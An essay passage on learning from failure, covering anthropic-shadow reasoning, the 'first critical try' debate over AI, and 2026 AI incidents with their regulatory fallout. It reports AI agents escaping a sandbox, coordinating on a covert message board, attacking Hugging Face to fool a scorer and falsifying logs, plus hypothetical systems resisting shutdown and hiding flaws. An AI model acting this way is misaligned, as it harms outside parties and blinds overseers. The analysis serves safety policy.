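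Testing for terminal failures is also difficult because the tests can cause them. If the true rate of terminal failure is 1 in 1,000 per use, ruling out a rate that high would take 3,000 clean trials, and with real trials there is a 95% chance that at least one causes the catastrophe. Testers therefore have to work where a failure is survivable, in a simulation or behind a barrier, and the result depends on how well the simulation matches the world or how sure they are of the barrier. Running more trials in the same simulation cannot measure either. This is why the physicists who worked on atmospheric ignition had to rely on theory.

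### Survivors' records and the anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past catastrophes are misleading because only survivors can read them. They claim that estimates based on how often events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions have occurred systematically understate the danger. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could have lived to observe.

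The formula had already appeared in Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q the chance that humans would survive it. Given that humans exist now, the probability that it occurred is:

P(catastrophe, given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is never more than P. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

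η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković's example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative account reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. He sets the probability of such an eruption, P, at 0.5 and the probability that people survive it, Q, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no such eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that have one. Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. The ratio of the true chance to the observed frequency, η, is 5.5. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, and Ćirković concludes that we can learn nothing from the past about events that nobody could survive.

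Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument about events that could destroy the Earth or everything near it. Life has lasted almost four billion years, but this is weak evidence that such events are rare, because observers would find a long past behind them however dangerous the universe was. To avoid this bias, they used the date of the Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Since the Earth formed rather late, they calculated with 95% confidence that such events are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart.

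Critics accept the formula but reject what people infer from it. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) imagines a catastrophe that kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, so its colour gives them no reason to change the estimate they get by counting catastrophes. The post argues that the same is true of survival. In its example, a person plays Russian roulette with one of two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who lives should be nearly certain of holding the safer gun. A player who thinks survival is uninformative would have no reason not to switch guns for the next round, and switching would almost certainly be fatal.

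Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, develops the objection in more detail. Suppose that people know Q and find k eruptions in n past periods, all of which they survived. The probability of that history is:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor does not depend on P, so it does not affect which value of P makes the product highest. The rest is the formula for the probability of k heads in n coin tosses, which is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency.

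In Ćirković's example, the apparent bias disappears once we include the chance of surviving. Suppose one eruption is recorded in eleven periods, the chance of surviving an eruption (Q) is 0.1, and the true rate is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. Among survivors, this record is about four times as likely at the higher rate, as the anthropic shadow argument says. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Thomas says the anthropic shadow argument commits a form of base-rate neglect because it considers what survivors should expect to see but leaves out how unlikely survival would have been. He makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom.

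A commenter on the 2022 post replies that people can never observe the histories in which they died, so they should condition every calculation on having survived. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so it may count humanity's survival as evidence, and a human with the same information about the Earth has no reason to reach a different estimate. This answer depends on contested principles about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas admits that not everyone will accept his. According to the 2022 post, the shadow returns if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, which seems a rather arbitrary group to choose. On balance the critics have the better argument, and a long record without catastrophe is evidence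 that the rate is low.

A more ordinary survivor bias still applies to institutions. Thomas describes a researcher who picks ten centenarians with the same diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet's effects, because the researcher chose people who had lived to 100. If the researcher had chosen them when they were young, their long lives would have been good evidence. Someone who studies how today's successful chemical companies manage risk has the same problem as the researcher who picked centenarians, because the companies that blew themselves up no longer exist.

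The records of dangerous technologies are also far shorter than the Earth's. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7% on the yearly chance of another nuclear attack. At that rate, another attack within a century would be almost certain.

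## Could the first serious AI failure be impossible to learn from?

AI systems already fail often, and their developers learn from many of these failures. The worry is that, at some level of ability, a system might cause a catastrophe that leaves no one able to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, uses the term "first critical try" for the first occasion on which an AI system could cause irrecoverable catastrophe if its safeguards fail. In the survival model, this is when q, the chance that a failure is terminal, stops being close to zero.

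### The case for yes

Investigators can study the wreckage of an air crash, but a capable enough AI system might stop people from correcting it. Suppose developers build a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues a goal they did not intend. If they noticed, they would shut it down or retrain it, and either would interfere with its goal. A system able to work this out would have a reason to prevent both, for instance by copying itself to computers elsewhere or persuading people to protect it. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined such a system emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then building microscopic weapons from the results. The argument does not depend on this example, only on the premise that some system could permanently stop people from correcting it.

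Developers would then have to get their safeguards right on systems too weak to do this. They shape a model's behaviour mostly by training, which rewards the outputs they want so that the model produces more of them. Because a single real takeover would be the catastrophe, they can only train in safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky doubts that it will. A weak system has no realistic chance of seizing control, so the fact that it never tries is poor evidence about a system that has one. He also expects ability to rise sharply at some point and break several safeguards at once. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants over a very long time, yet they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

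The remaining premise is that dangerous flaws may stay hidden. A system that expects to be corrected has a reason to behave well until it can resist. But Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that flaws can also become hidden without any intent to deceive. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems.

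Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main ways of training AI models, works similarly. People rate a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. This removes faults that raters notice and favours behaviour whose faults they miss. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it looked to the raters as if it had grasped the ball.

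Testing also fails when nobody knows what to test for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works as he wanted and he publishes the plans, but someone later realises that it is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking another AI for a list of dangers helps only if people can check the list. A medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder could not have judged whether an adviser was right that the powder would explode.

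If no system can permanently prevent correction, every failure is survivable. If some system can, but safeguards carry over well and flaws are visible early, developers will have had plenty of practice by the time it matters. Someone who gave each of the three premises an even chance, independently of the others, would see a one in eight chance that all three are true. That is far too high to ignore when everyone's life could be at stake, though it is not a prediction of disaster.

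### Survivors who cannot explain the failure

People might also survive a failure and still learn little. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for halting the development of superhuman AI. The book's online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to a copper wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire much worse. Six of the seven missions that NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

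Yudkowsky and Soares say NASA could learn from the fire because the agency was already close to a working design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison.

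This is a fair description of much of what companies do, though slightly too strong. In 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI linked the problem to changes in how it had trained the model, including a new signal based on users' ratings. That causal finding is useful, but it is closer to learning that a batch of aircraft came from a badly run factory than to finding the broken part.

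Yudkowsky and Soares also think people could draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster, because such a disaster would almost certainly involve a fairly weak system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. That response would not prepare them for a system that resists correction.

### What weaker systems can teach

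Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) says there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humans, perhaps abruptly and with no alarm beforehand. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

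Researchers can build small models that fail in the ways they fear. They can also test interpretability methods, which aim to show what a model is computing internally, against standards those methods do not yet meet. Christiano expects systems to become dangerous gradually, because developers train continuously as ability rises. Before any system can overpower humanity with exotic technology, he expects slightly weaker ones to have either caused harm in more ordinary ways or greatly sped up research, including safety research.

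He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities for long, because training keeps rewarding impressive work and so selects against models that hold back. Researchers can study deception before it is dangerous. Solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, but if they fail, those problems will stay hidden and they will probably lose anyway.

The reply is more convincing about hidden abilities than about hidden aims. A model could do excellent work at every stage and behave well because good behaviour earns rewards. Christiano agrees that, beyond some level of ability, systems with many different motives would all perform well in training, because performing well preserves their influence. Gradual progress gives researchers more models to examine, but each may pass the same tests whatever its motives.

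Christiano does not find his own reply very comforting. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what works, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so no one will be forced to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try adds far more to the institutional difficulty than to the scientific difficulty. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to the occasion at about even, and he became less confident after COVID-19.

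Other critics object to reasoning out a solution in advance, which is the alternative Yudkowsky's argument seems to leave. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that humanity has a poor record at this because long chains of reasoning accumulate mistakes when nobody checks them against experience. An argument with twenty steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being right throughout. The essay therefore recommends trying to make trial and error possible. This seems like good advice, though the same arithmetic applies to long arguments that AI will kill everyone.

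Wentworth has a reason to work on the cases where trial and error fails, since extra research matters mainly there. If trial and error can solve alignment, companies will solve it for commercial reasons, because customers will complain and engineers will fix the problems. One commenter on his post objected that he treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it may work to some degree and early research on imperfect methods could be what makes the difference to safety. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are too rare to matter. He gave little evidence for this, and it seems more natural to assume that trial and error works by degrees, since in most fields more testing finds more faults.

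*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it fully accepts correction. It still calls an attempt to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

### Slow adoption and strong defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a single decisive moment. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. A new ability affects the economy only after companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They also expect that a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that badly misunderstood instructions would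 fail while the stakes were low.

They want governments to invest in resilience, much as Wildavsky did. Where others would keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, they would strengthen the likely targets of an attack, such as computer networks and public health systems. A later essay in the same series, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take more drastic and less effective measures.

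Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to their essay, argues that AI's effects are hard to foresee, so institutions must be able to react quickly rather than rely on the "false comfort of prediction". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says their position on catastrophic risks is that there is work to do but we are on track.

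Many readers accept the economic account in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, but not its account of safety. The essay bases the two on different arguments. It treats slow adoption as a reason to expect gradual changes in employment, while its answer to misuse depends on resilience. Slow adoption therefore does not settle how dangerous a system could be before its wide release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that gradual effects do not show AI to be continuous with past technologies. It accepts that many of the essay's policies may be right, but supports them because AI is unusual.

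The argument from slow adoption does not cover developers, because a company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. If a system strong enough to resist correction appeared in such a setting, slow adoption elsewhere would offer no protection.

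### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI paused access to that model while it used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. It said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems, learning how they behave in use and improving the safeguards.

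OpenAI made its general case a year earlier in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single sudden jump. In that case, developers could only practise for the jump by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and says the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

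OpenAI gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first declined to release in full, as an example of the older approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released the model in stages in 2019, which looks much like iterative deployment. Brundage worried that the company was placing the burden of proof on people with concerns, so that it would keep releasing models unless someone could show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The passage's wording also seems to have changed. The copy in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* describes the earlier caution as "disproportionate", while the company's page now uses "outsized".

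Iterative deployment works well when a failure is visible, limited and similar to the failures that will follow. The 2026 episode met the first two conditions, since employees noticed the failures and the company could still withdraw access, but whether it met the third is unknown. People inside a company also tend to think the policy is working, because each failure they catch and repair seems to confirm it, as each shuttle that landed with a scorched O-ring seemed to confirm that the seal was safe. The 2026 episode also shows that tests before deployment can miss new kinds of failure, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know that a system is safe before using it.

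In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Continuous deployment needs such a rule, but the rule depends on OpenAI noticing the shift, so it is weak protection against a danger whose first clear sign might be the catastrophe.

### Losing control without an accident

Some AI dangers might never produce a failure that anyone could investigate. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay in which Christiano describes how society could lose control by getting what it measures. Trial and error works very well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but poorly for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. As AI makes the pursuit of measurable goals much more powerful, the measures diverge from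 the real aims.

A police force might want to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe, and a powerful AI system could do both by suppressing complaints and hiding evidence of police failures. Companies might use such systems to profit by manipulating customers, and investors might see their shares rise in value while losing influence over what the companies do. At first people would notice the problems and improve the measures. Eventually the arrangement would become too complicated for them to understand, and they might never agree on when things had gone wrong.

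Customers can leave a company that cheats them for a competitor, and voters can remove a government that governs badly. These remedies work only while people can tell that something is wrong, and a gradual loss of human influence may be hard to notice. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades because it made engines run more smoothly, while the lead harmed people's brains too slowly for a short test to reveal. Regulators eventually acted, partly because scientists could measure lead in blood. Human influence has no equally simple measurement, so people would have to decide in advance which powers they wanted to keep and check regularly whether they still held them.

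### Could safety work make the failure worse?

If an unrecoverable failure is coming anyway, delaying it could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. The philosophers present the parallel case for withholding AI safety measures as a puzzle with a repugnant conclusion, and challenge readers to find the faulty premise.

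The argument has four premises. First, there will be a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure. Fourth, people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The second and third premises have some support. InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered as an early example of more steerable AI, was also a much better product, and its methods led to ChatGPT and a lot of investment. In that case, safety work did help AI development advance, as in the climbing analogy. Cappelen and colleagues exempt aircraft maintenance checklists because they don't obviously make aviation more dangerous later. They would be more worried if safer flying were leading towards vehicles that carried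 millions of people at once.

Cappelen and colleagues expect critics to dispute that failure is certain. To do so, critics must show that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, so their reliability is limited. Near-perfect safety requires precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, chance will sometimes put attack ahead. The later this happens, the worse the results will be.

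These are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't complete the argument, which compares only the first failure in each case. A society that suffers an early failure will usually go on to build stronger systems, which could also fail. A simple model can include this. Let A be the damage from an early failure and B the much greater damage from a late one. Let p be the probability that safeguards prevent the late failure, and s the probability that an early failure shocks people into preventing it. Assume that safeguards always prevent the early failure.

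Expected damage with safeguards = (1 − p)B

Expected damage without safeguards = A + (1 − s)B

Safeguards are the better choice whenever p + A/B is greater than s, where p is the chance that safeguards prevent the late failure, s is the chance that an early disaster leads people to prevent it, and A and B are the harms of the early and late failures. Suppose the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the late one 10 million, so A/B is 0.001. If p is 10%, withholding safeguards makes sense only if s is above 10.1%. But if safeguards have no chance of preventing the late failure, withholding them makes sense as soon as s is above 0.1%. The case for withholding safeguards therefore depends heavily on assuming that they can't prevent the late failure.

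It also depends on people learning well from disasters, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt. They deny that a serious early failure would teach people enough, because slow institutions could not apply the lessons in time. Yet when they consider someone who can save a village from a terrorist who will later attack a town, they defend their argument by suggesting that the loss of the village might lead the town to increase its security. The town would then be learning from failure by adopting a safety measure.

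The argument is still a reason to be wary of safeguards that mainly help developers move faster. It doesn't count against limits on how powerful systems become, since these keep the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. They also accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down.

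### Does aviation's record say anything about AI?

Flying has become far safer since the late 1960s, which gives some hope that people will learn to manage AI in the same way. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked more broadly whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI just fine. He described a hopeful argument without endorsing it: if visible signs come before advanced AI, leaders will probably take precautions, as they did against asteroids. As reasons for doubt, he cited their handling of the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War, and the possibility that AI might arrive too suddenly.

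The asteroid example is weaker evidence than it seems, because looking for asteroids was cheap and required nobody to give up anything valuable, while restraint in AI might mean giving up enormous profits or a military advantage.

Aircraft that frequently crash do not sell, so airlines and manufacturers had to solve much of the safety problem to have a business at all. Christiano worries that AI companies may not face this pressure, because an unaligned product can still be useful. A model could earn billions even if its worst flaw would appear only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Even in aviation, commercial pressure did not always ensure safety, as the 737 MAX shows.

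Price compares AI with *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part they feared would fail, and an organisation had the authority to judge their advice, though it judged badly. Writing in 2023, he found no comparable institution for AI. He also warns that experts who give such warnings will often say things people do not want to hear, and that those with interests at stake will attack their motives.

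Humanity's wider record is no more decisive. Suppose historians listed twenty technologies that people once feared might destroy civilisation, and all twenty turned out to be survivable. By the rule of three, this record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15% for technologies of that kind. Applying that figure to AI also assumes that AI belongs on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor would say it does, while Yudkowsky would say that no earlier technology could resist its makers. They disagree about which record is relevant, so the record cannot settle the dispute.

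Aviation's success still shows that people can build very good institutions for learning from failure when failures are frequent, contained and traceable. Many AI failures may be like this. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, there is a transcript, and the user usually survives. Companies and regulators should learn from such cases as thoroughly as crash investigators learn from crashes, and they probably fall well short of that now. But aviation's record is evidence of competence only with survivable failures, and a failure on the first critical try is by definition not survivable.

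### Speed, similarity and detection

The two sides' forecasts would change if they agreed on a few facts. One is how much time people have between the first system that shows a dangerous flaw and the first that could use it to cause irrecoverable harm. Another is how likely people are to find the flaw in any one round of testing and use. If the probability of finding it is d in each round and the rounds are independent, the chance that it is still undetected after k rounds is (1 − d)^k.

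| Chance of finding the flaw per round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 76% |

If a round takes four months, the columns correspond to four months, one year and three years. The top row resembles Christiano's hopes and the bottom row Yudkowsky's fears. At a 30% detection rate, extra time makes the flaw much less likely to survive. If systems conceal the flaw, d may be close to zero and may fall as they become more capable, though the table assumes it stays constant. The flaw is more likely to remain after nine rounds at 3% than after one round at 30%.

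The third fact is how closely failures in weak systems resemble those in strong ones. If developers find and fix the flaw at the best rate in the table, but only half of the fixes still work in a stronger system, the flaw remains there 52% of the time even after nine rounds.

Researchers can measure some of this now by developing a safeguard for one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next, and seeing how much protection it still gives. To test detection, one team can train a hidden flaw into a model and ask another team to find it. Good results would favour iterative deployment, and poor ones would be a strong reason to slow down. But a flaw planted by people may be much easier to find than one hidden by a system more capable than its examiners, so success would be weaker evidence than failure.

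Unlike the other two, speed is something people can choose. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen and by critics of AI's present harms, and objects that such narratives treat the technology's path as settled. This is a little unfair to MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, but it is a good reply to anyone who treats the pace of AI as fixed. Developers who leave more time between generations get more rounds of testing. But if each round has only a 3% chance of finding a flaw, waiting three years instead of one lowers the chance that the flaw remains only from 91% to 76%.

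## How have institutions responded to AI incidents so far?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody died and investigation was still possible, so these incidents are a fair test of reactive competence.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, and kept the agents in an environment it thought was isolated. The agents got out and, between 8 and 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

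Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It told the public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

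OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In hindsight, both events were precursors of the July attack.

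OpenAI investigated quickly and published a technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) names the security company CrowdStrike as OpenAI's adviser. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

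METR and Redwood also found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most press accounts said instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a very large reasoning budget. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. The agents' training had also sometimes rewarded them for working around missing or broken tools. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This is a better diagnosis than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead one to expect from an AI company, though it explains what encouraged the behaviour but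 not what happened inside the models.

The outside investigators had much less freedom than the NTSB, which examined the airline as well as the captain after the Colgan crash. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it knew of irregular activity in May. Forlini gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, on which the transcripts concentrated. Either way, the investigators could explain what the agents did but not why people at OpenAI let the test run on.

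### How long the other cases took to come out

In July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches of outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Anadolu Agency reported that month that the breaches had happened during misconfigured evaluations and dated back to April. In its coverage of the Hugging Face case, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had disclosed nothing similar, but that this did not show they had had no incidents. By late August, Meta had made its own disclosure.

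More incident reports followed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model whose task was to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

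| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
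| Anthropic model sends false tip to police | July | October | Anthropic |

The Hugging Face case became public fastest, probably because the victim had a security team that could recognise an attack and had no reason to keep quiet. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, and it told the police in early October. Police criticised the delay, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew of the tip. A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference, because such deadlines usually run from the day of discovery. A duty to monitor models under test might have helped more.

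### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

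The definition of an incident in *California SB 53* (2025) explains his answer. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), this counts only if death or injury follows. Catastrophic harm also counts, which the law sets at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls counts too, unless it happens during a safety evaluation. The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time.

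The exclusion presumably spares developers from filing a report whenever a test detects the behavior it was designed to detect. That makes sense, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would attack a company that had no part in the test. The emergency office also told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable to exclude routine incidents such as stolen passwords, but this one was hardly routine.

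*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards while the state collects evidence for better rules later. If that is the law's purpose, the threshold works against it, because it kept the most informative event of the year out of the state's reporting system. The paper calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state emergency office, so they know the system well but are not disinterested.

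Some of the gaps were compromises. Legislators dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener believes it would have covered the breach. It might have, but an annual audit could easily have missed a message board that OpenAI's own staff saw and did not consider serious enough to stop the test.

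OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 22 August to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But developers can disagree about what the requirement covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

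### What GovAI would change

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September, makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case shows the reason for most of them. The paper recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the breach, and perhaps the June alert. It also recommends that independent investigators examine any sufficiently serious case, so that a company could no longer decide what the investigators were allowed to look at.

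GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. Hugging Face fought off the attack days before anyone linked it to OpenAI. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which matters because the agents had worked to falsify the logs of their actions. Companies would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the companies had made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. The NTSB's long frustration with the FAA suggests that checking repairs is at least as important as investigating incidents.

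The remaining recommendation is to try safe harbour arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that this is difficult because a report on what failed and what engineers knew helps someone suing the company as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation partly solves this problem by giving immunity to pilots who report to NASA, though not for accidents or crimes. A safe harbour for the June alert would be similar, but one for the breach itself would go considerably further and be harder to justify to Hugging Face.

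### Pauses, bills and promises

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first legislative response, a "kill switch" bill, two days after OpenAI's admission. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require that the most powerful models can be shut down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, and a company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

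A kill switch might limit the damage from a future incident, but it would have done little in July because nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were attacking another company, and Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

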